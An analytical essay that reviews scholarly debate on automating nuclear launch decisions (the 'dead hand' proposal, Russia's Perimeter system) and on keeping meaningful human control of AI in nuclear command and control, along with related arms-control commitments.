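Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, begin with the shrinking time leaders have to decide, which they put at six minutes at most. They consider three ways to cope without AI. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, for instance by moving missiles by road and rail, but it would have to accept many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leaders, before responding. It could watch for signs of an attack and strike first, a policy they call "antithetical to American values" but possibly better than destruction. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries,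 so that their leaders had equally little time and a reason to negotiate, but this would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

Their fourth option is an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and send the order. A person would still decide, but before knowing anything about the actual attack.

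Lowther and McGiffin qualify their proposal considerably. They call AI "no panacea" and point out that a program can learn Go through repeated play but has no series of nuclear wars to learn from. They write that the shortage of time concerns them more than whether AI is the answer. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up their solution as giving AI control of the launch button, which describes the mechanism fairly but omits these qualifications.

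The Soviet Union built a similar system called Perimeter. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that accounts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. On most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Lowther and McGiffin's system would go further by assessing the threat and selecting the response itself.

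| System | Who judges that an attack is under way? | Who chooses the response? | When does a person last decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy as stated in 2022 | Officers, with help from computers | The president | During the attack |
| Perimeter, on most accounts | The system's sensors | Local commanders, once they have launch authority | During the attack |
| Lowther and McGiffin's AI system | The AI | The AI, from options the president has approved | Before the attack |

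Cimbala does not endorse the proposal in any of the joint articles that cite it. In an article from about 2020, Lowther and Cimbala cite it once, in a footnote, to support the claim that the American command system is increasingly vulnerable to Russian attack. Their 2024 article uses it for the point about time.

Lowther and Cimbala also describe Perimeter in the 2020 article, as an example of how nuclear and cyber systems can interact unpredictably, not as a model to copy. They say it provides "automatic nuclear retaliation" if an attack kills or incapacitates the Russian leadership, using rockets that fly over Russia and send launch codes to the missiles. They leave out the local commanders, which makes the system sound more automatic than it does in most accounts. They also quote Timothy Thomas, who has written on Russian military strategy and wondered whether Russia might have a "cyber-Dead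 Hand" that would attack an enemy's infrastructure if Russia's own networks went down. Such a system would be dangerous even without nuclear weapons, because networks can fail by accident.

The same article contains a good argument against automated launch, although Lowther and Cimbala don't use it that way. They warn that one country might eventually take over another's NC3, perhaps through "botnets" (networks of hijacked computers) that wait inside it for years. They accept that this seems far-fetched at present. But automated launch would make such a takeover more dangerous, because the intruder wouldn't have to deceive the president, as they would if the system only gave advice.

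### The objection, and what became of it

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, thinks Lowther and McGiffin exaggerate the threat. He writes that over long distances a hypersonic glider such as Russia's Avangard is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so leaders would get more warning. Submarines with cruise missiles have been able to threaten Washington for decades.

His main objection, though, is that the software may not get reliable data. Before a crisis, an adversary has a strong incentive to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting starts, it will attack the satellites and networks that supply the software with data. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, but a nuclear warning system under attack may be unable to distinguish real signals from false ones. Designers could make the system tolerate missing or contradictory data, but O'Brien asks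 how it would then do any better than the people it replaced.

O'Brien thinks AI should be "a decision-aid, not the decision-maker itself". In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk loading cargo at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts didn't connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. He thinks automation could make such connections almost at once.

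Lowther and McGiffin anticipated some of this criticism in their 2019 article, arguing that every option carries serious risk, so a critic has to compare AI with the alternatives. O'Brien does propose alternatives, including mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. The criticism evidently didn't persuade Lowther and McGiffin, who published *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks in March 2024. Lowther's essay with Cimbala followed 18 months later, and its position is hard to reconcile with that of the 2024 article unless a decision the president makes in advance counts as human control.

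Automation may also make nuclear threats more believable, as supporters of the "dead hand" would hope. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries, including Britain, with nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

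Schwartz and Horowitz take this as a warning. A nuclear threat is normally hard to believe when carrying it out would bring retaliation, because a sane leader would hesitate at the last moment. Automation removes that hesitation for an invader as well as for a defender. The survey participants weren't in a real crisis, and a real government would have to convince its enemies that it couldn't switch the system off. Still, the experiment suggests a motive for automating launch that is separate from short warning times.

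### Johnson and the limits of Cold War theory

James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues that existing deterrence theory does not fit the age of AI. He may be right, because deterrence works by making people afraid of what will happen if they attack, and software does not feel fear. A government that sends a threat also may not know how the other side's software will interpret it.

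Cimbala is more conservative. He ends his 2025 essay by distinguishing the character of war, which changes with technology and strategic thinking, from its nature, which he describes as a permanent environment of competition, uncertainty, chance and friction. On this view, AI changes how countries fight and deter each other, but strategists can still use the old concepts to understand those changes.

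Cimbala and Johnson disagree less than it seems. NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* describes Johnson's book, *AI and the Bomb*, as applying Cold War ideas such as deterrence and strategic stability to AI, so Johnson hasn't abandoned the old theory. Cimbala claims that leaders may no longer be able to absorb a first strike and then retaliate. If that were true, it would undermine deterrence by punishment, which is central to Cold War theory. Cimbala's account of war's unchanging nature is also so general that no technology could prove it wrong.

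Johnson's other main contribution is an analysis of how machine advice can shape a decision that stays formally human. Suppose a program ranks three ways for a president to respond to an attack but leaves out waiting an hour. The president chooses freely among the three and nobody has delegated anything, but the program has excluded what may be the best option. Cimbala's 2025 warning about delegation concerns drones that act without human oversight, so it doesn't cover this case. His and Lowther's worry about "dangerous optimism" is closer, but it concerns leaders who override procedures, while Johnson's problem can arise when everyone follows them.

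### Horowitz on time and confidence

Michael Horowitz is more doubtful than Cimbala that anyone can say yet what AI will do to nuclear stability. He writes in his 2026 article that the evidence can't support even a weak empirical claim, and that people can argue logically for either side. He argues that both sides may be right at different times, depending on how well people's confidence in a technology matches what it can do.

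He divides the life of a technology into three periods. Early on, people tend to trust it too much, and a warning officer might accept a false alarm. After some disappointments they may trust it too little, even as it improves, and the officer might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz compares this with the Union generals in the American Civil War who stuck to muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. With enough experience, people come to trust the technology about as much as its performance warrants.

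Nuclear warning could probably never reach the third period. Officers can learn from experience how often a system raises false alarms, but not how it performs in a real nuclear attack. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train such systems on simulated data. He also allows that slightly too little trust might be the safer mistake for missile warning.

Horowitz predicts that the more confident a country is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would find automation more tempting than the United States would. He sees Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, as a logical result of its weakness in conventional forces. This prediction fits Cimbala's argument about pre-emption, which also applies best to countries with small, exposed arsenals. The "dead hand"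 proposal fits less well, because it came from the United States, which has many submarines at sea. Horowitz's theory can explain the proposal only if Lowther and McGiffin lack the confidence most American officials have.

AI could weaken that confidence by helping an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts that it will do so easily. A mobile launcher can move after a drone spots it and before a weapon arrives. Underwater drones have little power and limited communications, which would make it hard for them to follow a submarine. Even watching the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take a huge number of sensors. If he's right, the forces that allow a leader to wait should remain fairly safe unless several other technologies advance along with AI.

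Horowitz also considers whether the danger itself might make governments careful, which Cimbala's essay doesn't discuss. Militaries want weapons that work, and leaders don't like to limit their own choices about nuclear use. But he shares Cimbala's concern about speed. A country that fears losing a conventional war within hours might adopt launch on warning, or give commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

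All three scholars think AI can endanger stability long before any machine has the power to launch. They also think the outcome depends on what frightened or overconfident people do with the technology. They make little use of one another's work. Lowther and Cimbala quote a 2016 article by Horowitz on autocrats, and Schwartz and Horowitz link to Johnson's book when they say Russia might automate nuclear use. Cimbala's 2025 essay mentions neither Horowitz nor Johnson. Horowitz's 2026 article opens with a long list of studies of AI and nuclear risk, none by Cimbala or Johnson.

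### Cimbala's talks, and the promises governments have made

Cimbala's remedy is negotiation. In the 2025 essay he hoped that a peace agreement in Ukraine would let the United States and Russia resume talks on a successor to New START. He wanted them to discuss shorter-range nuclear weapons and protocols for nuclear first use, because Russian doctrine seemed to be growing more permissive. He also wanted China to join. He doubted it would accept cuts, but thought experts could start by clarifying China's thinking about strategy and arms control.

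This plan would not regulate AI directly, but it might still help, because a government that understands an adversary's doctrine is less likely to mistake a stray drone for the start of a war. In *The Future of Strategic Nuclear Arms Control*, Cimbala and Lowther also treat AI mainly as a source of uncertainty. They suggest that Chinese mastery of AI might make American leaders less interested in arms control, particularly if the United States fell behind. They consider any agreement unlikely.

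New START has since expired, and Schwartz and Horowitz put most of the blame on Russia. That removes the framework that Cimbala and Lowther wanted to use as a starting point, along with the limit of 1,550 warheads. Cimbala had partly prepared for this. In another Global Security Review essay, from January 2025, he wrote that treaties might be the least likely form of future arms control, and listed alternatives such as unilateral declarations, codes of conduct and joint statements. (He also insisted that arms control is useful only if it serves American interests.) He doesn't mention AI there, but governments have made their main promises about AI and nuclear weapons in these looser forms:

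- In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every critical step in informing the president's decisions on nuclear use and in carrying them out. Horowitz notes that Britain, France and China have also said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons.
- In February 2023, the United States published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It concerns military AI in general, and Horowitz reports that sixty countries have endorsed it.
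- In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, as Shanahan recounts.

None of these promises is a treaty, so a later government could abandon them fairly easily. Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, wants Congress to require human oversight by law, which would make the promise harder for a later president to drop. She calls such a law essential but insufficient. It would bind only the United States, and Russia, which has Perimeter, isn't on Horowitz's list of governments that have made the promise.

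Verification is also difficult because inspectors can count missiles but, as Horowitz points out, nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. He also expects the countries that feel least secure to be the least willing to give up automatic launch. He suggests a more modest agreement in which countries would share information about their autonomous military systems, modelled on the one American and Soviet leaders made to prevent incidents at sea. At least in peacetime, this would do more than talks on first use to prevent mistakes like the misread drone in Cimbala's essay.

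### A human who only approves

The usual objection to these promises is that a human in the loop may just approve whatever the machine recommends. For example, software might report an attack, estimate that it is almost certainly real and recommend a response. The president would have six minutes to decide and only evidence that the software had already processed. If the president approved, the government would have kept its promise, but the outcome would be close to what Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

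The value of a human in the loop as a safeguard depends on how often that person would reject a false alarm. The invented warning system in the previous section produced about 36 false alarms in a century. An officer who rejected 90% of them would let about four through, while one who rejected 10% would let about 32 through.

Even the second officer is better than none, and requiring a person to act makes it harder for a software fault or an intruder to start a war alone. So the objection is a reason to ask for more than a human signature. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* calls for "meaningful human control" of nuclear decision-making, and to be meaningful, that control must include at least time to think, some evidence from outside the software, and the freedom to say no. Cimbala's demand that leaders have time to deliberate with their advisers is therefore more useful than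 a rule that only specifies who launches, although he doesn't explain how to guarantee that time.

The American promise of 2022 partly addresses this, because it covers the actions that inform the president's decision as well as those that carry it out, whereas the 2024 agreement covers only authorisation and execution. Practice may be outpacing both commitments. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that countries are already integrating AI without adequate safeguards, and calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for ways they could fail.

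The New Republic argues that reassurances about a human in the loop have drawn attention away from "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. Even if a country left all its launch decisions to humans, it could use AI to find and disable its rival's weapons, which would give the rival a stronger reason to fire first.
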